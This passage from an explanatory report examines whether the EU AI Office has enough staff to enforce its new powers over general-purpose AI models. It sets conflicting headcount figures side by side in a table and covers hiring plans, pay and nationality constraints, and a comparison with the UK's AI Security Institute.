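SaferAI, a research group, and other organisations had urged the Commission in an open letter to use its powers early. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Six months ends in early February 2027, so a formal case in December or January would still fall within that period.

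### Is the team large enough?

The published staff figures seem to conflict, partly because they count different things. Virkkunen gave the most authoritative figures in a written reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, before the powers took effect. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Stan gives the lower figure of 36. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts the number of people joining the Office at 38.

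| Staff | Who is counted | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 125 | Whole AI Office | Autumn 2025 | Transformer |
| More than 140 | Whole AI Office | Before August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Over 40 | Safety unit | Before August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | Unit that evaluates models | 28 July 2026 | Stan |
| 71 | Safety and regulation units together | About 30 July 2026 | Politis |
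| 38 | "Additional" staff | 31 July 2026 | McNeil |

The figures of 36 and over 40 almost certainly describe the same unit, since evaluating models is the safety unit's job. The gap could come from departures or from whether staff on loan from national governments are counted. Either figure fits a combined total of 71, which leaves 30 to 35 people in the regulation unit. The 38 "additional" staff are harder to explain, because no other source mentions a group of that size arriving in July. The number may be a garbled version of the safety unit's size or of the Commission's hiring plans. The European Commission still gives "more than 125" on its web page, which is probably out of date.

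The European Commission says those plans are for about 40 contract posts over 2027, mainly in the two enforcement units. It is looking for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, according to the Commission's *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026). If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027.

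That is well below what the critics consider necessary. Voss has called for at least 200 staff in these two units. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The UK's AISI, which had no comparable law to enforce, had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical.

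The Commission has also struggled to meet its own hiring targets. In autumn 2025 it planned to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought the Office to about 160 staff. Some months later, Virkkunen put the number at "more than 140".

Transformer attributed the difficulty to pay, nationality and slow procedures. Job advertisements offered roughly $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. That is good pay in most fields, but leading AI companies can pay technical staff more than $1 million. EU pay scales are rigid, according to the staffing consultant András Baneth, so the Office can't simply outbid other employers. Its staff must also be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many of its technical jobs.

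Risto Uuk, the newsletter's author and head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, said that hiring takes months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The institute has long pushed for stricter AI rules and, as the article discloses, donates to Transformer's publisher. But Uuk's complaint is credible, because the Office took 18 months to find a head for its safety unit.

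Virkkunen's reply to Müller focused more on the staff's competence than on their number. She said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports their department. By 10 September, ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The Office can also bring in independent experts for evaluations and consult the Scientific Panel. As reported, the reply did not address pay, nationality or the speed of hiring.

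How many people the Office needs depends on how it chooses its cases. Touzet advised concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models. About 40 mostly technical people with outside help could plausibly examine two or three of those providers closely, but they could hardly do so for more than 30 companies while also handling incident reports and whistleblowers' tips. The regulation unit can't lend them many people because it has to write guidelines and assess overdue standards.
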